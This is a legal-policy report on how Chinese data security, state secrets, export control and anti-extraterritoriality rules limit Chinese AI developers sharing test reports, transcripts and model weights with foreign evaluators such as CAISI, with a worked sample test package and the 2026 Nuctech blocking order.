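# Chinese legal constraints on sharing AI models and evaluation data with foreign governments

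## What foreign evaluators ask for and which Chinese authorities decide

Several bodies of Chinese law govern whether a company or laboratory in China may let a foreign government examine an AI model, take a copy of it, or read its test results. No single statute covers the subject. The rules come from data security law, state secrets law, export controls, the regulation of generative AI services, and orders that forbid compliance with foreign demands. Much of this law dates from 2026, and some is still in draft.

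These legal constraints now matter in practice because governments test AI models themselves. They check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards hold. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does most of this work. Its formal agreements are with American developers, but it has also assessed Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. For that assessment, CAISI used its own tests and Z.ai's self-reported results.

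### Eight kinds of access

CAISI's dealings with American companies roughly show what a government tester wants when a developer cooperates. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in its May 2026 notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

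A Chinese developer could offer much less than this, or in principle more. The table lists kinds of access roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Kind of access | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Published scores | How the developer's model did on tests that the developer chose to report. |
| Full test reports | How the developer arrived at its scores, and whether the methods and transcripts bear them out. |
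| Test questions | Whether a test measures what its name promises, and how other models do on the same questions. |
| API access: sending queries to a model that stays on its developer's servers | How the model behaves for an ordinary user, with its safeguards on. |
| Pre-release access: testing before the public can use the model | Which dangers the model carries while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. |
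| Safeguards-off access: a version without refusal training and filters | The most the model could do for someone who got round its protections. |
| Inspection in China | What goes on inside the model as it answers, and whether the developer's records match its claims. |
| Weights held abroad: a copy of the numbers the model learned in training | Whatever the tester has the time and skill to find, since whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. |

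Foreign evaluators can currently learn very little from published safety scores. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may well have run tests in private, which is why a foreign government would ask for the reports.

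"Reports" can mean several things, though. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts what developers might disclose by level of detail. In the most limited disclosure, a developer says only whether its internal results contradict the outside evaluator's. OpenAI gave the American evaluation group METR this kind of assurance that they did not. A fuller disclosure adds the method, sample size and margin of error. The fullest includes complete reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Transcripts let an outsider see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. They can also contain hazardous material, such as details about particular pathogens, so a developer has reasons to withhold them even if the law allows sharing.

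Querying the model directly lets evaluators test it without relying on what the developer says, but a poor answer from a public API may mean either that the model can't help or that it is refusing to. Testing a version without safeguards removes most of that doubt. Even then, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and the result depends on the tester's skill at writing them. Time is also limited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers are mostly limited to running tests they already have.

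The deepest access lets testers watch the model's internal activity and retrain it on new material to bring out hidden abilities. A developer can provide many of the same tools without handing over the weights, by offering a special API to a model on its own servers. It can also invite the testers in, with screened staff, escorts and a supervised reading room for documents. Chinese law treats sharing a test report, handing over weights and hosting an inspection as different acts, and different offices decide on them. A test report is data, while weights are a copy of the technology itself and an inspection involves foreign officials working on Chinese soil.

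The table's order does not hold for the many Chinese models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A foreign government can run these models at home and remove their safeguards without asking. It would still have to request the developer's test reports, training records and next model, which the download does not include, as well as any model whose weights the developer has not published.

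### How Chinese rules rank

The force of a Chinese rule depends on who issued it. China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an English text of the statute on lawmaking, sets out the order. Laws rank highest after the constitution, and are passed by the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee. Administrative regulations come next. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues them over the premier's signature. Departmental rules rank below these. Ministries and similar bodies make them, often under titles such as "measures" or "provisions". A ministry may use a rule to carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, it may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights.

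Rules from different ministries have equal authority, each within its own field, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. So a developer cannot rely on one ministry's approval for a matter that another ministry regulates.

The limits may not hold firmly in practice. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) draws on work by the Yale legal scholar Jamie Horsley to argue that the internet regulator's legal basis for making rules is inconsistent. The agency sometimes cites three data laws together as its authority and sometimes notes that it needs the State Council's authorisation. Cory adds that China has no independent judiciary able to review the state's access to data. Cory is a critic of Chinese data policy, but it is hard to dispute that a company that thinks a ministry has overstepped has little prospect of a quick ruling against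 it.

A catalogue has legal force only because a law or regulation attaches duties to the items it lists. The technology export catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which may not leave China, and restricted technologies, which need a licence to leave. The ministries that keep the catalogue can change which technologies need a licence without a change to the underlying law.

Many Chinese technical standards are formally voluntary (the "T" in the prefix GB/T marks a national standard as recommended), but companies follow them because regulators judge compliance against them. The main drafting body is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to Cory, each industry's regulators have to follow TC260's 2024 standard on classifying data, GB/T 43697-2024, when they draw up their own lists of "important data", a protected class under the Data Security Law. TC260 also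 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks that reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced an earlier version to two bodies under the internet regulator and reported that the regulator itself had guided the project. Developers therefore have reason to follow the framework, since the people behind it will later judge their models.

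Drafts influence companies for a similar reason. The State Council must publish its draft regulations for comment unless it decides otherwise, and ministries commonly publish theirs too. A draft creates no duty, and Chinese rules generally do not apply retroactively. But a joint test can take months to arrange, so a company planning one must consider the rule that may be in force by the time the testers arrive. Sometimes a binding measure accompanies the draft. The AI export controls that China proposed in October 2026 are still a draft, but Announcement No. 48 already requires exporters of the listed technologies to report their exports beforehand.

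### The authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the widest reach. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. It runs model filing, in which regulators assess and record a generative AI service before its public launch, and providers submit their filings to its local offices (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). It also regulates exports of important data. The CAC is both a state and a Communist Party body, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision reflects regulation or party policy. Cory found no public record of direct bilateral dealings between the CAC and any US government agency, which makes it harder to arrange an exchange of test results.

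The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export control, including licences for restricted technologies, and can use trade measures against foreign pressure. In sensitive cases, higher-ranking bodies can step in, especially the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026).

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets innovation policy. It also works with MOFCOM on export control, contributing to the catalogue and to the technical side of licence reviews. The Ministry of Justice handles legal assistance requests from foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies for evidence located in China. It also houses the office that prepares State Council regulations.

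Two further bodies deal with secrecy. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees how organisations classify and guard information, and can rule on whether disputed material is secret. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, investigates when its officers suspect that someone has passed protected information to a foreign body, usually after the transfer has happened. Developers do not apply to it for a licence.

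A foreign government would probably deal first with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which represents China in AI talks but, in Asia Society's assessment, lacks the rank and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage the industry. Asia Society also finds a gap in both China and the United States between those who know how to test models and those with the power to decide. CAISI, for instance, has no authority over whether a company releases a model. Because of this gap, Chinese diplomats could agree to exchange test results and still need the CAC, MOFCOM or the secrecy administration to allow it.

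### Who tests models in China

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which sets industrial policy and technical standards, oversees the most active state-run testers. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has published safety evaluations since April 2024 (ChinAI, *Abandoned?*). In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A second institute led by the ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build another benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it would cover 31 risks, with attention to content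 safety, privacy, fairness and resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). That list overlaps only partly with CAISI's, which centres on national security. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, supports the CAC's security assessments.

Other testers are government-backed research institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built a Chinese-language test of model values with Fudan University, and in July 2025 it published a framework for managing risks from the most capable ("frontier") AI models. It worked on the framework with Concordia AI, a non-state AI safety organisation in Beijing that runs its own public monitor of model risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has testing expertise, but in 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, an export blacklist, which would complicate any work with CAISI.

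Foreign officials are most likely to hear of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders include CAICT, the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories, and Peking and Tsinghua universities. Tsinghua University presents it as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes abroad, and a second study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to them. The comparison is loose, because Asia Society describes CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that the similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was missing from the member list. A government that signed an agreement with CnAISDA would still have to find out which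 member held the test results and which ministry that member answered to. The ministry can also affect how the law applies, since results held by a state body may count as official information when the same results held by a private company would not.

### Forbidden, allowed with approval, unregulated

A rule may forbid a proposed transfer, allow it with approval, or not apply to it. If the rule forbids the transfer, no official can lawfully consent to it. If the rule requires approval, the developer first needs a licence, a security assessment or some other official consent.

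The rules apply together, so the strictest one prevails. If a developer wants to send a foreign government the transcripts of its own red-teaming, export controls might not cover them, but data security law might still require an assessment if they contain important data. Any transcript that contains a state secret could not be sent.

Approval requirements also vary in strictness. Officials can refuse an ordinary licence, but under automatic licensing they grant a simplified licence more or less on application. Registration under Announcement No. 48 is lighter still because it requires only a report before export, not a licence. The report still gives MOFCOM advance notice of the export, and the ministry can then look for another rule that applies.

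## The Data Security Law and requests from foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the competent Chinese authority's approval. Chen (2025), in *China Law and Practice*, treats it as a blocking statute, a law that stops people from complying with foreign demands. The model for such laws is a French act of 1980. Hong Yanqing (洪, 2021) writes in *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据*, an article on cross-border data access, that France passed it to obstruct a US antitrust investigation of French shipping companies.

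Whether Article 36 applies to an AI test depends mostly on who receives the results. Separate rules on important data and personal information cover transfers to any recipient abroad, so a developer may still need permission even when Article 36 does not apply.

### What Article 36 covers

The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Test scores and transcripts clearly fit this definition, and on a literal reading so do a model's weights. Article 36 makes no exception for trivial or harmless data.

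The Data Security Law's restrictions on giving data to foreign authorities apply to data stored in mainland China, wherever it originated. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) write in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* that the restrictions cover files created abroad and kept on a Chinese server, but generally not files created in China and stored abroad from the start. A company can't escape the restrictions by first sending files to an overseas affiliate if it already expects a foreign authority to become involved.

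Article 36 covers data stored in China, so a developer that ran its tests on servers in Singapore could probably hand over the results without triggering it, though moving the weights to Singapore would raise export control questions. API access is harder to classify. The model's answer doesn't exist until the foreign tester sends a query, so it is hard to describe as data stored in China, but the developer's log of the session does fit that description. A developer can also provide data without sending it abroad, for example by showing a file to a foreign enforcement officer in a Beijing reading room.

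The duty falls on everyone in China. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) points out that this includes multinational companies operating there. When a foreign affiliate collects the data itself, Zhou and colleagues think the Chinese company could still be liable if it knew or helped.

The law doesn't name the "competent authority". When the law was a draft, Hong urged legislators to set out procedures and time limits for approval, and to explain how approval would relate to the security assessment that some data exports need, but the final text did neither. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology partly filled this gap with its 2023 trial measures on data security, *工业和信息化领域数据安全管理办法（试行）*. The measures cover software companies, which need the ministry's approval before they give data stored in China to foreign industrial,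 telecommunications or radio enforcement bodies.

Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law and any treaty or agreement China has joined, or on the principle of "equality and reciprocity". Reciprocity allows case-by-case cooperation where no treaty exists. The existing channels were built for court evidence and police work, and they are slow. Hong cites American research that put the average wait for a foreign request to the US government at ten months. China could instead negotiate an agreement on model testing with another government, as it did with the United States for audit papers in 2022. Such an agreement would give Chinese officials a legal basis for approving requests and, if well drafted, set a deadline for doing so.

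Chinese agencies can get data much more easily. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security services need data for an investigation or for national security, provided the agency has completed its own approval procedures. Cory thinks this difference is deliberate. In a joint test, Chinese officials could therefore obtain the whole file and decide how much of it the foreign side saw.

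### From answering requests to volunteering data

The first draft of the law was much narrower. Its Article 33, in DigiChina's *China's 'Data Security Law (Draft)'* (2020), applied when foreign law enforcement bodies "need to consult" data stored in China. The data holder had to report the request and wait for permission, but the draft set no penalty for failing to do so. The second draft, in April 2021, added judicial bodies and fines but still covered only data that a foreign authority had requested.

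The final version of the law dropped the reference to a request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a company now needs approval even to volunteer data, for example when it reports its own possible bribery to American investigators. They think the rule could also apply to routine financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

This change matters for AI testing because a Chinese developer would normally be volunteering the data. Under the first draft, a laboratory that offered CAISI its own test report could have argued that the article didn't apply because nobody had asked for the data. Now the laboratory has to argue instead that CAISI isn't the kind of body the article covers.

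Article 48 sets the penalties.

| Breach of Article 36 | Organisation | Managers and others directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Order to correct; possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| With serious consequences | Fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan; possible suspension of business or loss of licence | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

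A fine of five million yuan (roughly $700,000) wouldn't matter much to a large developer, but losing its licence would. Personal fines might matter too, since they could fall on the head of legal affairs, the data protection officer and whichever executive approved the transfer.

### Whether a testing institute is a law enforcement body

Neither the Data Security Law nor the industry ministry's measures define "law enforcement". The Chinese term, *zhifa* (执法), is broader than the English phrase, which suggests police and prosecutors. Hong uses it for administrative enforcement as well as criminal justice. The ministry's reference to foreign industrial and telecommunications enforcement bodies supports this broader reading, since those bodies are regulators.

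A foreign regulator with power over AI companies is therefore very likely covered. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from model developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act. A Chinese developer answering such a demand with data stored in China should assume it needs approval. Beijing also has newer tools against European demands. In May 2026, the Ministry of Justice used a separate regulation against an EU investigation of the scanner maker Nuctech, as Mei (2026) describes in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*.

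It is less clear whether the law's restriction covers CAISI, which tests models but can't punish a developer or stop a release. On the broad reading, CAISI's lack of enforcement power doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues say the law's wording could literally cover American courts and any executive branch of the US government, which would include a unit of the Commerce Department like CAISI. But their examples are the Department of Justice and the SEC, which both investigate and bring cases. They were also writing for multinational clients before the law took effect, and they recommended a cautious interpretation because there was no official guidance.

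Under the narrow reading, whether a foreign body is covered depends on what it does. Legislators could have written "every foreign government agency" if they had meant that, and they had used wider language before. Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, passed in 2018, forbids anyone in China to give evidence or assistance to "foreign countries" in criminal matters without official consent. Some Chinese scholarship also supports a distinction by purpose. *数据主权视阈下数据跨境流动监管合作及中国因应*, an article on data sovereignty, argues that transfers for business need different regulation from transfers for law enforcement and the courts. A voluntary safety test looks more like a business transfer, although the article doesn't discuss AI testing.

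The narrow reading fits the text better, but it may not protect a developer if the results are shared outside CAISI. The Commerce Department also enforces US export controls, and CAISI's agreements with American developers let staff from across the government join tests. If an export control investigator joined the test or later read the transcripts, a law enforcement body would have the data. Zhou and colleagues' advice on overseas affiliates suggests that a developer who could foresee this would need approval at the outset. A developer relying on the narrow reading would want a written promise that the results stay inside CAISI, and most would probably ask a Chinese ministry first anyway.

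Sending the results to a private evaluator such as METR should fall outside Article 36, unless the evaluator is collecting them for an enforcement body. Jones Day warned, however, that the restriction might also affect foreign parties gathering evidence for civil disputes.

If a test leads to a criminal case, the 2018 law applies as well. According to Hong, legislators added Article 4 to resist foreign "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning demands that bypass Chinese authorities. The article carries no penalty of its own. Seven bodies, including the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of State Security, jointly issued detailed rules only in April 2024. *中国颁布刑事司法协助新规，助力跨境刑事涉案资产追索* (Liao (廖), 2024) reviews these rules from the standpoint of asset recovery. An ordinary model evaluation isn't a criminal matter, but its transcripts could become evidence if American prosecutors wanted them for a hacking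 case.

### Sending data abroad to any recipient

The rules on data exports apply whether the recipient is a government, a university or a parent company. They depend on how sensitive the data is and, for personal information, how many people it concerns.

Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires regions and ministries to draw up catalogues of important data. It applies a stricter system to core data, which relates to national security, the economy's lifelines, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, compare important data to what the US government calls controlled unclassified information. Their example is large-scale traffic data that reveals how a city's economy is running.

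Under the industry ministry's measures, a software company's data is classed as important if its leak or misuse would affect national security in a key field, and as core if the effect would be serious. The listed fields include biology and artificial intelligence. A company must identify such data itself and file a catalogue of it with its local regulator, which has 20 working days to review the catalogue. These definitions give officials wide discretion. A laboratory could reasonably treat a set of dangerous biology questions as ordinary data and find that its regulator considers them important data.

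Article 31 restricts the export of important data, and the CAC carries out the security assessment. In its published answers on the 2022 assessment measures, *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, the CAC says that data is also exported when a foreign organisation can view or call up data stored on a server in China. Remote access to a document archive therefore needs the same clearance as sending the documents. The CAC has 45 working days to complete an assessment after accepting an application, and can extend the deadline. Most outside evaluations last less than 45 working days, so the clearance process would have to begin long before the model was ready.

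Core data is even harder to export, but exports are not banned outright. In 2021 the ministry proposed a ban for its sector, as *正当其时*, by Duan, Cai and Wang (段, 蔡 and 王), noted at the time. But the final measures allow important and core data to leave China after a security assessment. Before a company gives core data to any other organisation, its local regulator and then the ministry must also review the transfer. Breaching the core data system carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and can be a crime in serious cases.

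In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the export rules so that a company must seek an assessment for important data only if the authorities have told it that the data is important or have published a description that covers it. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*), in force since January 2025, repeat this relief, which gives it more legal weight than a CAC rule alone would. The company must still identify and report important data under official guidelines.

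The 2024 change also raised the limits for personal information. The original measures required an assessment once a company had sent abroad the data of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The general limits now count from 1 January of the current year:

| People whose data the company has sent abroad this year | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, nothing sensitive | No assessment, contract filing or certification |
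| 100,000 to 1 million, nothing sensitive | File a standard contract with the CAC or obtain certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, sensitive information | File a standard contract with the CAC or obtain certification |
| More than 1 million, or more than 10,000 with sensitive information | Pass a security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health records, bank details and biometric data. Operators of critical information infrastructure face stricter rules. Some transfers, such as those needed to book a customer's flight, are exempt. Even below the limits, the company needs a lawful reason for the transfer and must tell the people concerned.

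Free-trade zones can write their own "negative lists" of data that needs clearance to leave the country, and data not on a zone's list can leave without clearance. Beijing's 2025 edition, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, has a section on AI training data. The data it treats as important includes "high-value sensitive data" from research and development that bears on the industry's competitiveness, such as source code, foundation model data and test data. The section also covers text, images and audio that could endanger national security or public health if leaked.

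That wording would cover much of the material a foreign evaluator wants. But a note limits the section to companies exporting training data, defined as the samples used to train a model, and test results don't fit that definition. The list is evidence of how officials might classify such material, but it doesn't settle the matter. It also suggests that commercial value alone can make AI data "important".

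The authorities enforce these rules. According to Cory, they penalised Dior in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC has since set up a data security division with enforcement duties, and they expect more cases in 2026.

### A sample test package

Suppose a private laboratory in Beijing wants to send CAISI the results of its own tests on an unreleased model. The package contains overall scores, red-team transcripts, prompts from real users and a set of biology questions. The data is stored on servers in China, the laboratory isn't a critical infrastructure operator, and nothing in the package is a state secret.

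If CAISI counts as a law enforcement body, every item, even a single score, needs approval under Article 36. The table is based on the assumption that CAISI is not such a body.

| Item | Position under the data rules |
|---|---|
| Overall scores | Unregulated |
| Ordinary red-team transcripts | Unregulated once names and other personal details are gone |
| Transcripts revealing undisclosed software flaws | Forbidden |
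| Real user prompts | Contract filing, certification or security assessment, depending on numbers and sensitivity |
| Biology questions from published sources | Unregulated in most cases |
| Biology questions with unpublished hazardous detail | Security assessment if officials class them as important data; further review if core |

The scores are the easiest to share because they identify nobody and reveal little about how the model works. The remaining doubt is whether Beijing's mention of "test data" covers scores as well as test questions. The laboratory could also publish the scores, which would make them available to CAISI. Under the industry ministry's measures, it would first have to consider the effect on national security and the public interest, and it couldn't publish if the effect would be major.

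The laboratory needs to sort the transcripts by content. A conversation in which the model refuses to write an insulting poem raises no problem. One in which the model finds a working attack on a power company's control system might be important data, because its leak could endanger the public. If the attack uses an undisclosed software flaw, a 2021 rule on security vulnerabilities prohibits those who find the flaw from passing it to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Cyber tests are among CAISI's highest priorities, so the laboratory might have to remove the most informative transcripts.

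User prompts can contain sensitive information, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. If 3,000 people's prompts contain such information, the laboratory needs certification or a standard contract, unless an exemption applies. A US government agency would be unlikely to sign the contract, which requires the foreign recipient to accept supervision by Chinese regulators. If CAISI counted as law enforcement, Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law would separately require official approval, in terms close to those of Article 36 of the Data Security Law. The laboratory would do better to remove everything that could identify a user, or to write artificial prompts with the same features. Properly anonymised data is no longer personal information, and the test would be almost as useful.

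The biology questions are the hardest to classify. Questions taken from textbooks and published papers are probably ordinary data, although a collection can be more sensitive than the individual questions. Answer keys that explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily could well be important data. The laboratory would then need a security assessment, a data security agreement with CAISI and a check on CAISI's ability to protect the material. Human genetic data would need clearance under separate rules, and technical details on an export control list could need a licence.

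The laboratory could first send the scores, the cleaned transcripts and the published questions, and apply for permission to send the rest. CAISI could use the transcripts to check some of the scores, but it couldn't reproduce the results on the most dangerous tasks. Sending the weights as well would change the legal position considerably, because export controls may apply to them and the October 2026 draft singles out models trained on core data.

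## The 2026 orders against EU data demands to Nuctech and JD.com

In April 2026 the State Council issued a regulation that lets the government forbid everyone to cooperate with a particular foreign investigation, a blunter measure than Article 36 of the Data Security Law. China has used it twice against the European Commission, the EU's executive, in May over the scanner maker Nuctech and in August over the online retailer JD.com. Neither case involved AI, but in August the Commission gained similar powers to demand data from AI developers, including Chinese ones that offer models in Europe.

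### How Decree No. 835 works

The regulation, State Council Decree No. 835, targets "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning a foreign state wrongly applying its law to people or conduct outside its borders. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 7 April 2026. It took effect on publication on 13 April, according to Reed Smith's *China issues Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Article 4 claims extraterritorial jurisdiction for China itself over conduct with an "appropriate" connection to the country.

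Article 6 makes the State Council's "rule-of-law department" responsible for identifying improper measures, working with other agencies. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* identifies this department as the Ministry of Justice. Companies can suggest measures for the ministry to examine, so a developer that receives an unwelcome foreign demand could ask the ministry to block it.

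The *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), as published by Xinhua, require the ministry to consider whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The ministry must also consider any "other factors that should be considered", which Reed Smith notes leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

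If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may announce this publicly. Read literally, Article 6 forbids compliance with any improper measure, even if the ministry has made no announcement, but a company can hardly know that a measure is improper until the ministry announces it.

The main provisions are these:

| Article | What it provides | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Duty not to carry out an improper measure or help to do so; exemptions on application | Everyone, though only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption |
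| 8 | Malicious entity list: visa bans, asset freezes, fines, and limits on trade, investment and receiving data from China | Foreign organisations and people who promote the measure or take part in it |
| 12 and 13 | Inspections, interviews, correction orders and prohibition orders | Those who comply or help, or in the case of inspections are suspected of it |
| 14 | Lawsuits to stop the compliance and recover losses | Those whose compliance harms a Chinese citizen or organisation |
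| 17 | Fines, and limits on government contracts, travel, trade in technology and moving data across the border | Those who breach a prohibition order or evade countermeasures |
| 18 | Prosecution under existing criminal law | Those whose breach amounts to a crime |

Mei's commentary on the Nuctech order places the exemption in Article 5 and the right to sue in Article 8, but they are in Articles 6 and 14 of the decree.

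An applicant for an exemption must give reasons and specify how far it needs to comply with the foreign demand. The decree sets no deadline for the ministry's answer. It also doesn't seem to provide for applications from foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company would probably need to apply on behalf of its European subsidiary.

An announcement under Article 6 and a prohibition order under Article 13 have different consequences. The announcement is a blocking order addressed to everyone. In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), the lawyers Deming Zhao and Sitao Zhu argue that ignoring it exposes a company to lawsuits but doesn't lead directly to administrative penalties. On their reading, the penalties in Article 17 apply only if the ministry then issues a prohibition order to that company and the company disobeys it. This reading fits the wording of Article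 17 and gives officials room to warn a company before punishing it. For an AI developer, losing the right to send data or technology abroad could be worse than the fine, whose size the decree doesn't specify.

Zhao and Zhu expect China to use the malicious entity list mostly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers. If China listed an outside AI evaluator that had worked on a foreign investigation, it could bar everyone in China from giving that evaluator data, even for an unrelated voluntary test.

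Companies that only hold someone else's data could also be sued. If a Chinese cloud provider gave a developer's training logs to a foreign investigator in defiance of an order, the developer could sue it. Such suits are rare so far. White & Case mentions one publicly reported case under a similar right to sue in the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021.

Article 19 of the decree preserves the special rules in other laws on data security, export control and judicial assistance, according to the full translation by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security. An exemption from the decree would therefore probably not replace the approval that Article 36 requires. MOFCOM's 2021 blocking rules are narrower than the decree because their Article 2 covers only foreign measures that restrict normal business between Chinese parties and third countries. MOFCOM first used them on 2 May 2026, against US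 sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026).

### Nuctech: 21 mailboxes on servers in China

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments gives companies an unfair advantage in the EU market. From 23 to 26 April 2024, Commission inspectors visited Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for the contents of employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries answered that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their email was on the parent company's servers in China.

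The Commission first told them to preserve the mailboxes. On 8 May, it told them to hand the mailboxes over by the start of the next round of inspection, which it later set for 27 May. Van Bael & Bellis (2026), the firm that appears to represent Nuctech, says there were 21 mailboxes. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* explains that a company that obstructs such an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

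Nuctech's subsidiaries went to court on 29 May. They argued that the Commission had no authority over documents in China, and that the group would break Chinese law, including Article 36, by handing them over. They also asked the court to suspend the inspection until it decided the case.

The president of the EU's General Court refused Nuctech's request on 12 August 2024. In the order, *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president reasoned in part that if conduct outside the EU has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects inside it, the Commission must be able to ask for information held outside the EU too. Otherwise companies would have a reason to keep their data abroad to thwart investigations.

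The president also found gaps in Nuctech's evidence. The subsidiaries hadn't explained why they couldn't open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They hadn't shown that the Chinese criminal provisions covered the emails, that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, or that they had looked for a lawful way to provide the information. The president held that, in any case, the court had to judge the Commission's decision by EU law, not Chinese law.

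Nuctech lost its appeal against this refusal at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 21 March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the court's vice-president treated possible Chinese fines as a financial loss, which isn't normally enough to justify a suspension. The court found the threat of prosecution or of losing a business licence too uncertain or too poorly supported.

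Both rulings were interim, so they don't settle whether the Commission may demand the mailboxes. The judges heard the main case on 14 April 2026, the day after Decree No. 835 appeared. Much of the argument was about whether data is "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", as the Foreign Subsidies Regulation puts it, when that entity is a subsidiary and Chinese law requires approval before the data can leave China. The General Court had not ruled by mid-June. The Commission had already opened an in-depth investigation into Chinese grants, tax breaks and loans to Nuctech in December 2025.

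China's Ministry of Justice issued its order, the first under the decree, on 15 May 2026. It called the Commission's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities in the Nuctech case improper and forbade anyone to carry it out or assist it. The ministry complained that the EU was "wantonly" demanding extensive and unnecessary information located in China (translation from Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech*, 2026). It also cited MOFCOM's January 2025 finding that the Commission's foreign subsidy investigations were a barrier to trade and investment. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Chinese side also accused the EU of singling out Chinese companies and cited the data security rules on foreign authorities. Mei notes that the two ministries also complained that the Commission had pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information.

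The order would strengthen any new claim by Nuctech of urgent harm. In 2024 the company could offer the judges only general statements about Chinese law, but now it can point to a published ban on this specific investigation. The order may do little for Nuctech's main case, because the judges have already said at the interim stage that EU law decides whether the demand is valid.

Mei considers the order largely symbolic for companies based in the EU with no assets in China, and expects the Commission to ignore it. But Nuctech's parent and the servers are in China. The Commission can fine the subsidiaries or draw conclusions from their failure to respond, but it can't easily get the emails if the people who run the servers obey the Ministry of Justice.

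### JD.com: bank records and a takeover

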